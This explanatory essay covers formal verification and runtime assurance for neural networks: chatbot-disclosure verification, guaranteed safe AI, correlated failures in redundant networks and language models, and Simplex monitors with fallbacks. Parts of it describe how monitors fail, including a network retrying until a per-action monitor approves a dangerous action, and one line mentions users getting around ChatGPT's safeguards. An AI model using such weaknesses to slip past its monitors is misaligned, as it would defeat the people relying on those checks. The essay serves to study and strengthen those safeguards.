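Language adds another difficulty because sentences are discrete and can't be changed by small numerical amounts, as the brightness of a photograph can. Verification therefore takes place in an embedding space, where a language model has turned each sentence into a list of numbers.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, apply this to chatbots that must disclose that they are machines when a user asks. The chatbot has to recognise the question however the user phrases it. The team takes one such question and generates variants by introducing typing errors, changing words or rephrasing it completely. They convert all of these to vectors and find the smallest box that contains them. The verifier then has to prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as a question about the chatbot's identity.

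This is the origin of safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers that α,β-CROWN solved completely in the 2026 competition. Its vectors have 30 numbers, its classifiers have one hidden layer of 128 units, and the time limit was 20 seconds per instance, so computation is not an obstacle here.

Casadio and colleagues call the obstacle the embedding gap. Usually, only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to any sentence. Enlarging the region takes in more unseen phrasings but makes it harder to verify. Boxes based on sentence variants were easier to verify and contained more unseen phrasings than regions of a fixed shape around a single sentence. But a counterexample may be a point that no sentence can produce, in which case it reveals no real fault.

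A box can also contain sentences that don't belong in it. One question in the study was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. Such errors are hard to find because nobody can turn the points in a box back into text.

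The proof also doesn't cover the embedding model, which is much larger than the classifier. It applies to a new phrasing only if the embedding model places that phrasing inside a verified box. A deployed chatbot could check with little computation whether each message falls inside a box, but it would have no such check for whether the message belongs there.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In all three workarounds, "for all" refers to a set learned from data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, makes the most ambitious proposal for proof. It accepts that every guarantee depends on a model, and would make that model explicit enough for people to examine. It defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which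 effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. At Level 0, there is no world model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, roughly like the runway generator. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at Level 4, someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. The scale for specifications goes up to Level 7, a complete account of everything people want. The Audi characterizer resembles Level 4 on that scale, which is a logical formula in which neural networks define some of the terms.

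Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. They cite ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The bridge comparison supports theory over trial and error, but the load on a bridge is much easier to specify than a pedestrian in an image.

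In the paper's proposal, the world model can contain a set of possible human behaviours rather than an exact prediction, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under each of them. The highway theorem in KeYmaera X treats the car in front this way, since that car may brake at any time. For self-driving cars, the paper proposes a full set of rules for specified scenarios and a smaller core of safety rules that a backup system follows outside those scenarios. Monitors would check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold.

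### Is the world too complicated to model?

Critics doubt that an adequate world model can exist. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a forum post, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. It adds that even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data on the initial state of the world, which would be very difficult to obtain. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise argues that one proposal would in effect require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

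Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They would infer such facts from data and allow generously for uncertainty. But a cautious model can make the guarantee useless. If the model assumes that a child might run out from behind any parked car, a provably safe car has to crawl past every one.

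Their main reply to the charge of complexity is that the guarantee can account for doubts about the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that decides ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so with an ε of one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5% probability of a safe hour. Lowering the bound on risk to one in a million per hour would require an ε of about 3 in 100 billion. The true risk may be far lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, because no proof can supply it.

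They also argue that an AI system would need an accurate model of the world to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, so such a model must be possible. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the highly capable systems that most concern them. It doesn't help with a driving network, which can kill someone without any plan. And a model accurate enough to carry out one plan may not be enough to bound everything that could go wrong.

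The last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least explicit. This is true, and it is an advantage over the generator and the embedding boxes, whose omissions are hard to see, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

Some of this dispute is about forecasts. Steve Omohundro, one of the 17 authors, replied to the forum post that he agreed with most of its specific comments but drew different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, also an author, describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. This could make some networks far easier to verify. But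 addition has an exact definition. To prove that code extracted from a pedestrian detector is correct, someone would still need to specify what a pedestrian looks like.

### Where Safeguarded AI stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

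In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis from May 2026, moves the £18 million intended for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

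ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the need for faster results, and doesn't present it as a retreat from hard specifications. Power grids and other physical systems remain within its scope. But safe behaviour is much easier to specify for a firewall than for a car driving through a city, because a firewall's inputs are data packets in a documented format. Success with firewalls would therefore be weak evidence that safe behaviour can be specified for systems that rely on cameras.

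Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is therefore also funding ways to help people write and audit them, and monitors that check during operation whether new observations still fit the model.

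## Redundancy by running several networks and comparing their outputs

An engineer who has no formula for what a pedestrian looks like can still run two camera networks on the same image and compare their answers. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the car can slow down. The comparison works the same way whether the networks have a thousand weights or a billion. It misses an error only when both networks make the same error on the same image, so the benefit of the second network depends on how often that happens.

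### Copies, versions and voters

The second network can be a copy of the first. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) presented the same image to a trained network 10,000 times and got the same scores every time. Comparing identical copies can therefore reveal a hardware fault, but not an error that the network has learned.

Copies of conventional software sometimes do better. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The system survived 82% of its software failures, because many of them occur only in a particular internal state and the two copies were rarely in the same state. A network that computes its output from the current image alone has no internal state that could differ between copies.

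N-version programming is also meant to protect against design faults. Several teams write separate programs from the same requirements, the programs run in parallel, and a voter passes on the majority output. With only two versions, the voter can detect a disagreement but can't resolve it, so the system needs a safe response. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), give two examples. When the two programs disagree, the flap control of the Airbus A310 disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount, and railway signals around Gothenburg turn red. With three versions, the system can continue after one fails.

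Cost limited the use of N-version programming, since *N* versions cost roughly *N* times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. A developer can also produce several neural networks without more programmers, by repeating the training from different random starting weights.

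Suppose that each of three versions fails on a random input with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the vote fails whenever at least two versions do. All three fail with probability p³. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three possible pairs. The vote therefore fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If each version fails once in 1,000 inputs, the vote fails about three times in a million, which is more than 300 times better. If each version fails on more than half of its inputs, voting makes the system worse.

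### Why separate development doesn't make failures independent

Programs written by two teams that never communicate and share no textbooks will still usually not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, using only the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input x. For neural networks, this is the share of training runs whose resulting network gets x wrong.

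Since the versions are developed separately, two of them both fail on a given x with probability θ(x)². Let E stand for the average over the inputs that occur in operation. Then

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The second step uses the definition of variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. A single version fails with probability E[θ], so two versions that failed independently would both fail with probability (E[θ])². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

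Suppose that θ is 0.1 for 1% of inputs and zero for the rest. Each version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, and both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴. If their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 10⁻⁶, a hundred times lower. They are not independent because when the first version fails, the input must be among that 1%, where the second version fails one time in ten.

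The failure probability of two-out-of-three voting also rises, to the average of 3θ² − 2θ³, which is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. Voting now makes the system less than four times as reliable as one version, whereas the independence formula gives a factor of more than 300.

Adding more versions helps as long as most versions get each input right. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. A vote among five versions then reduces failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs takes 17 versions, while five would be enough with independent failures. If more than half of all versions fail on some input, the majority will probably be wrong there, and adding versions makes this more likely. Neural networks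 could easily fail together in this way if a type of scene is missing from all their training data.

### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs hard. The probability that both versions fail becomes

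E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the covariance is negative, the two versions together are more reliable than they would be if they failed independently.

In the earlier example, suppose that half of the hard inputs are night scenes and the other half have glare from the sun. If method A has a θ of 0.2 at night and zero in glare, and method B has the reverse, each version still fails with probability 10⁻³, but they never fail together. If the separation is less complete, with values of 0.15 and 0.05 instead of 0.2 and zero, both fail with probability 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is only a quarter lower than without forced diversity and still 75 times the figure for independent failures. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify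 assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

Diversity can make a majority vote worse. Suppose there are three equally common types of hard input, and version A always fails on types 1 and 2, B on types 2 and 3, and C on types 1 and 3. On each type, two of the three versions fail, so the vote fails on all three types, whereas three copies of A would fail only on types 1 and 2.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

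Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

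Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 7 in 10,000. But on 1,255 inputs more than one program failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities shared failures even though the universities were on opposite sides of the country. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all the same inputs. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in total, so if the two had been independent, they would most likely have had no failures in common.

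Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 4 in 100,000 for three-version systems, about 17 times lower than for single programs. If the same programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million. Littlewood and colleagues add that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An engineer who builds only one system therefore can't rely on the average.

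Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that 200 tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In their own experiment with six programs, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

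Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments' failure rates, where published, were worse than their own. They also argued that a short specification leaves programmers more freedom, whereas UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in detail. Their best argument was that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. As far as they could find, the UCLA group had never published a test of whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, ran such a test with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

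This is good evidence for their narrow claim that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently. It doesn't show how strongly failures would be correlated in a professional system, because the Knight–Leveson programs had only a few hundred lines each.

Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, although certification didn't rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separating the teams would have restricted the discussions between software and system engineers that help catch errors in the requirements.

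### Pairs of neural networks

Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights correspond to two teams in Eckhardt and Lee's model. To make the networks differ more, developers can vary their training data, architecture, training method or sensors, which is forced diversity in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

It is easier to estimate θ for networks than for programs. Littlewood and colleagues considered θ practically impossible to estimate for a new program, because this would require many independently written versions. A company could train 100 small networks and count how many misread each test image. This gives an estimate of θ for those images, but not for scenes missing from the test set. Retraining also doesn't remove errors in the data. If the people who labelled the training images overlooked cyclists behind parked cars, every network learns from the same faulty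 labels.

Doran and Reif measured shared errors in networks that read handwritten digits. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Two of their networks were fully connected and three were convolutional, an architecture designed for images. Networks with the same architecture differed in the number of bits they used for weights and activations. The system compares two networks, accepts a digit only if both agree on it, and otherwise returns "undecided". The dangerous case is when both networks agree on a wrong digit. The table's figures for independence are calculated by multiplying the two networks' error rates.

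| Pair | Errors of each network | Same wrong digit | Both wrong, if independent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 1.60%, 1.51% | 1.12% | 0.024% | 0.73% |
| Two convolutional | 0.42%, 0.39% | 0.24% | 0.0016% | 0.30% |
| One of each | 1.51%, 0.42% | 0.17% | 0.0063% | 1.52% |

The two convolutional networks gave the same wrong digit about 150 times as often as both would be wrong if their errors were independent. The better of the two made 39 errors, and the comparison missed 24 of them. The mixed pair missed 17 errors, even though one of its networks is much weaker, but the difference between 24 and 17 is small enough to be chance. The mixed pair also left 152 images undecided, compared with 30 for the convolutional pair. A machine that sorts letters can pass undecided images to a person, but a car needs a safe response to each one within a fraction of a second.

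Varying the training data helped less. Doran and Reif trained two convolutional networks of the same design on separate halves of the training images and added their scores. The pair was right 99.57% of the time, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the images. Doran and Reif consider this a promising direction, but adding the second network only made up for the accuracy lost by training each network on half the images.

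They also tried varying the input. One network had misread 11 images of the digit 8. When they rotated these images through a full circle, the network recognised each one at some angle, but in operation nobody would know which angle to trust without already knowing the digit. Littlewood and colleagues describe a similar experiment with the Knight–Leveson programs, in which a second attempt with a slightly different input still failed between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.

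Different sensors are a stronger form of diversity because they respond to different physical effects. Darkness makes the images from two cameras harder to interpret at the same time, but it has little effect on radar. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that redundant hardware has the same problem. If the components' failure probabilities vary with operating conditions, the system will be less reliable than it would be if they failed independently, though forced diversity can in theory make it more reliable than that. Even with different sensors, the networks interpreting their signals may still find the same situations hard. For example, a child almost entirely hidden behind a van is difficult for both a camera network and a radar network.

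### Shared errors in language models

Researchers have much more data on language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Questions from the HELM leaderboard have three wrong options each, so random choices would match a third of the time. The study found substantial agreement between models, and two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models that had the same developer or base architecture, or were similar in size.

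More accurate models also shared more of their errors, which suggests that as models improve, comparing their outputs will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

This agreement rate doesn't account for how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that does. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers per question. The measure is the number of pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong.

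Suppose that one model wrongly answers C in two of its five attempts, another does so in three, and all their other answers are right. Of the 25 possible pairings of their attempts, six have both models wrong, six have both right, and 13 have exactly one wrong. The measure is therefore 6/19, or 32%, which is the share of faulty pairings that an engineer would miss by comparing the two outputs. The same calculation for Doran and Reif's digit readers gives 61% for the fully connected pair, 44% for the convolutional pair and 10% for the mixed pair.

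All of these figures depend on correct answer keys. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer, but for six of these the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. A wrong label is harder to notice when every network makes the same mistake as the person who labelled the driving scene, because the test then counts the networks' answers as correct.

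The percentages for language models don't apply to driving networks, which have different tasks and training data. But they show that we can't assume models from different developers fail independently.

### Why voting on actions is harder

Two networks can choose different manoeuvres that are both safe, so disagreement between them doesn't always mean that one is wrong, unlike in handwritten digit recognition, where each digit has only one right answer.

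Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s and a pallet lies in its lane 45 metres ahead, with free space on both sides. One network steers left around it and another steers right, both without braking. The third stays in the lane and brakes fully at 5 m/s², which stops the car after 40 metres. Each of these actions is safe. If the voter averages them, the steering commands cancel out and the car brakes at a third of full strength, so it would need 120 metres to stop.

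Taking the median of each command is even worse. Engineers often use medians to combine sensor readings, because a single extreme value has little effect on the median. Here the median steering command is "straight ahead", from the third network, and the median braking command is "none", from the other two. The car hits the pallet at full speed, although no network proposed driving straight ahead without braking.

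The voter could instead treat each manoeuvre as a whole and look for a majority. Here there is none, so the system would have to fall back on something else even though all three networks were right. The voter also needs a tolerance, because two steering commands are almost never exactly equal. If the networks propose moving 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 metres to the left and the tolerance is half a metre, the second agrees with both of the others, but the first and third disagree. A wider tolerance would solve this but could hide real errors.

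Votes at successive moments can also conflict. If the majority votes for left now and right a tenth of a second later, the car may steer towards the pallet. Committing to the first manoeuvre prevents this, but the car then carries out that manoeuvre even if it is wrong.

One bad action can also make the next decision harder for every network. *On Machine Learning and Structure for Mobile Robots* (Wulfmeier, 2018) describes this problem for networks that learn by imitating experts. Their training examples come mostly from good driving, so a small error can take the car into a situation that the examples don't cover, where further errors are more likely. If three networks learned from the same drives, such a situation is unfamiliar to all three, and θ rises for all of them at once. Tests on recorded images don't reveal this, because the networks' outputs don't affect the next image.

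Designers can avoid some of these problems by having the networks vote earlier, on questions with one right answer, such as whether the lane is blocked. A single planner then chooses the action, so that step has no redundancy. Yes-or-no questions also have only one wrong answer, so two networks that are both wrong always agree.

Alternatively, one network can propose a manoeuvre while the others check only whether it is acceptable. Two different safe plans then no longer count as a disagreement. A simple verified monitor can also check the manoeuvre instead of another neural network.

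## Redundancy by pairing the network with a verified monitor and fallback

A monitor only has to verify that, after the network has driven for another fraction of a second, a much simpler controller could still prevent an accident. It doesn't have to identify the best manoeuvre. The Simplex architecture works this way. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating controllers during operation. A neural network can replace the untested controller.

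The following steps repeat at a fixed interval, for example ten times a second:

1. The sensors report the state, and the network proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out which states the machine could be in at the next check if it carries out the action.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe from all of those states.
4. If so, the switch passes the action on to the brakes and steering. If not, it passes on the fallback's action instead.

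The monitor can't intervene between checks, so it has to predict whether the machine will still be in a recoverable state at the next one. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback, starting from it, can avoid every unsafe state and, within a set time, reach a condition in which it can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For a car facing an obstacle, that condition is standing still. A car 10 metres from a wall and approaching it at 20 m/s is not yet in an unsafe state, but it can no longer recover because it can't stop in time.

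### A guarantee that holds for any network

Stated informally, the theorem behind the architecture is that the machine never enters an unsafe state, whatever the network proposes, if four premises hold:

- The machine starts in a recoverable state.
- The monitor is sound: it passes an action only if the machine stays safe until the next check and is then in a recoverable state.
- The fallback, starting from a recoverable state, keeps the machine safe and in recoverable states.
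- The sensors report the true state, and every check finishes on time.

Under these premises, a machine that is in a recoverable state at one check will also be in one at the next, because either the monitor passes an action that leads to a recoverable state or the fallback takes one that does. The machine is also safe between checks.

This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so unlike a proof about the network itself, it remains valid when developers retrain or replace the network. A bad network makes the fallback take over more often, so the car may be slow and unpleasant to ride in, but it doesn't crash.

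*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that allows for errors in the monitor. Before each decision, the monitor computes a set of approved actions. The probability of an accident over a whole run is at most the sum, over all checks, of the probability that this set contains a dangerous action, plus the probability that the safety case for the fallback fails. The bound holds even if someone swaps the network for a malicious one during the run, provided that the network can reach the actuators only through the monitor. This condition is easy to overlook in a car, where many computers share the same wiring.

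They also show how a common type of monitor loses this guarantee. Suppose the monitor tests one proposed action at a time and wrongly approves 5% of dangerous ones. If the network can try again after each rejection, and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that the monitor approves at least one dangerous action is 40% after ten dangerous proposals and 92% after fifty. Many planners work by trial and rejection, so this can happen without malicious intent. Approving a whole set of actions at once avoids the problem, because the error probability then applies to the entire set, however many actions the network tries.

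The premise about sensors is harder to satisfy. If a clear road and a blocked one produce identical sensor readings, a monitor can't reliably stop the car on the blocked road and let it drive on the clear one. Wan and colleagues prove that no amount of further observation through the same sensors helps.

### Stopping for an obstacle

A car is again driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, this time with brakes that can slow it at 6 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the network may accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s² between checks.

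In the worst case, the car covers 2.01 metres before the next check and reaches 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 34.0 metres. The monitor can therefore give the network a free hand only while the gap is at least 36.0 metres. In general, for speed *v*, interval *T*, acceleration *a* and braking *b*, the gap must be at least

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

A longer interval or weaker brakes make the monitor more cautious:

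| Time between checks | Braking | Fallback takes over below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 36.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 47.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 61.3 m |
| 0.1 s | 4 m/s² | 53.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 3 m/s² | 70.0 m |

The monitor must assume a deceleration that the car can achieve on the road it is driving on. If it assumes 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, the car can hit the obstacle at almost 12 m/s (42 km/h), even though every component has worked as designed. If the designer assumes 3 m/s² to be safe, the car starts braking 70 metres from the obstacle, even on a dry road.

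Old sensor data has a similar effect to a longer interval. At 20 m/s, a measurement that is 0.1 seconds old overstates the gap by 2 metres. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, warns that too much delay in perception can invalidate a guarantee about physical safety.

The monitor can be less strict if it checks the action the network proposes. At a gap of 35 metres, it can't allow the car to accelerate or even hold a constant speed. But if the network proposes to brake at 1 m/s² or more, the car will still be able to stop after the next check, so the fallback isn't needed yet.

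The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the network. Suppose the fallback takes over at 36.0 metres and brakes for 0.1 seconds. The car is then doing 19.4 m/s with a gap of 34.03 metres, and the formula requires only 33.96 metres at that speed. If the same threshold applied in both directions, the network would regain control at once, accelerate, and trigger the fallback again at the next check. The passengers would feel the car brake and accelerate several times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore has the switch return control only once the system is safe and stable, which in practice means a larger margin than the one for taking over.

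### Shields, barrier functions and traffic rules

Several research fields have developed similar methods, which differ in what they check and how they change the action.

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, and a shield prevents it from carrying out dangerous actions. Kim and colleagues describe a version called model predictive shielding. At each check, the shield simulates taking the proposed action until the next check and then switching to the fallback. If the simulated machine stays safe and reaches a condition such as standstill, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. This is the same check as in Simplex, but it uses simulation during operation instead of a formula worked out in advance. Designers therefore don't have to calculate the whole set of recoverable states, which is often the hardest part, but they need a simulation that is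 accurate and fast enough.

A control barrier function filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the system safe. It uses a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, this can be the spare distance m = d − v²/12, where *d* is the gap and v²/12 is the distance needed to stop. The filter allows the spare distance to shrink, but only at a limited rate:

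dm/dt ≥ −k·m

The constant *k* is for the designer to choose. The closer the car gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. At a given speed, this inequality reduces to a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ 6(k·m/v − 1)

With *k* = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may no longer accelerate once the gap shrinks to 53.3 metres, which leaves 20 metres to spare. At 43.3 metres it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 33.3 metres it must brake fully. If the network already brakes hard enough, the filter changes nothing. A larger *k* lets the network drive freely for longer but then requires more sudden braking. With *k* = 10, for example, the filter allows acceleration at 20 m/s until the gap is about 35.3 metres. These figures assume that the filter acts continuously, so a real one needs some extra distance for the time between updates.

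*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains how the driving rules of that name fit into a Simplex system. Each rule pairs a condition on the current positions and speeds with a "proper response", a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if it starts while the condition holds. The monitor checks the condition and the fallback carries out the response.

When one car follows another, the required gap is the result of the formula above minus w²/(2B), the distance the car in front needs to stop from speed *w* with emergency braking *B*. Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for comfortable braking and 8 m/s² for emergency braking. With these values, a car driving at 20 m/s needs a gap of more than 34 metres if the car in front is driving at the same speed, and more than 59 metres if it is stationary.

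The proofs assume that other drivers follow principles such as not cutting in recklessly. Each rule also covers only one type of situation, such as following a car or crossing a junction, and Hasuo acknowledges that covering them all would take an enormous effort. In a Simplex system, an incomplete set of rules still protects the car in the situations it covers, but the network drives unchecked in the rest. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than "for any network output" suggests.

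The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends distinguishing between different kinds of guarantee. A proof for a simplified model, a proof that allows for disturbances of limited size, and successful tests on real hardware each support a different claim about safety.

### Proofs about the whole architecture

The theorem is easy to prove in outline, but someone still has to prove its premises for a real design. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) tried to have a computer prove them. They divide situations into four levels of risk: safer, safe, unsafe and bad. The network drives at the "safer" level, and the fallback takes over when the level drops to "safe". The car may pass through "unsafe" situations while it recovers, but never through "bad" ones.

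The computer has to prove that the interval between checks is short enough that the monitor can't miss a "bad" situation, and that the fallback can return the car to the "safer" level within a given number of checks. Nigam and Talcott showed that the two proofs together cover trips of any length, provided the car can't skip the "safe" level between two checks.

For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 m/s, with checks every 0.1 seconds, the proof about the interval took less than three minutes. The tool found cases where the car did not recover within four checks, but it proved recovery within five for some versions of the scenario, taking ten to twelve minutes for each. Nigam and Talcott originally defined the levels by distance alone, but the levels almost coincide near standstill, which made recovery hard to prove. They therefore also counted a car as "safer" if it was very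 slow or very far away.

For a car following another, the tool completed both proofs only under the assumption that the car in front never brakes harder than 2 m/s², about a quarter as hard as an emergency stop. With that limit raised to 5 m/s², it proved recovery with a very aggressive fallback but did not finish the proof about the interval within an hour.

They also found that the plain rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety leave no margin for a fallback to act in, because a car is either above the required distance or already in the "bad" category. They created intermediate levels by calculating the required distance for response times of one, two and three checks. The braking example has the same kind of margin, since the fallback takes over at 36.0 metres although the car could stop in 33.3 metres.

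Kobayashi and colleagues used Event-B, a method in which engineers start with a coarse model and add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new model still meets the old one's requirements. Their coarsest model requires only that a car pulling over always keeps enough distance to stop at its target. The next one divides the controller into a network, a fallback and a switch, and the last one adds the exact times for which the fallback cruises and brakes. The network may do anything physically possible.

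The proof attempt also helped them design the switch. They found that it has to look two cycles ahead, because the network stays in control for the current cycle and the switch's choice applies only from the next. In the braking example, this would raise the threshold from 36.0 to 38.7 metres. A designer relying on intuition could easily miss the extra 2.7 metres. However, the team had to complete all the proofs by hand because the tool's automation was weak for real numbers. They also assumed that the other vehicles keep a constant speed, and they left out sensor errors.

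Both of these models assume that the switch itself works. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, examined the switching logic of a car with several monitors and backup controllers. Depending on which parts have failed, the car can drive normally, make a detour to a repair shop, or stop in one of three ways: comfortably, quickly or by emergency braking. They described the design in mCRL2, a language for modelling components that exchange messages, and checked five requirements:

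1. The system never reaches a deadlock, a state in which no component can do anything further.
2. Exactly one working component is in control at any time.
3. Normal driving changes to a detour, a comfortable stop or a quick stop when necessary.
4. A detour changes to an emergency stop when necessary.
5. A comfortable stop changes to a quick or emergency stop when necessary.

An early version met all five requirements when the connection between components could hold one or two messages. With room for three, the tool ran for more than ten days and found a deadlock. Messages about a faulty sensor had filled the connection when another component needed to send a detour command. That component waited for space without reading the messages that were taking it up. Fu and colleagues fixed this by letting the component read messages while it waits. The final model has more than a billion states and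 meets all the requirements.

A road test would be very unlikely to reveal such a fault, which is a good reason to verify the switch. But the model assumes that the monitors detect every fault, that switching takes no time and never fails, and that only certain combinations of faults occur. If the network overlooks a pedestrian and no monitor notices, the proof doesn't apply.

### A fallback that has saved pilots

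F-16 fighter jets have used a system of this kind since 2014. The unverified controller is the human pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness in a tight turn and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the aircraft's position, performance and a digital map of the terrain to determine whether a collision is imminent. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (MobyGeek, *Pilots Passed Out Mid-Flight, AI Software Got The Aircraft Back Up Automatically*).

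In one case reported by Fighter Sweep, an aviation blog, a student pilot's aircraft was diving at 652 knots (about 1,200 km/h) when the system began to pull up at 8,760 feet. The aircraft went from loss of control to recovery in less than 30 seconds.

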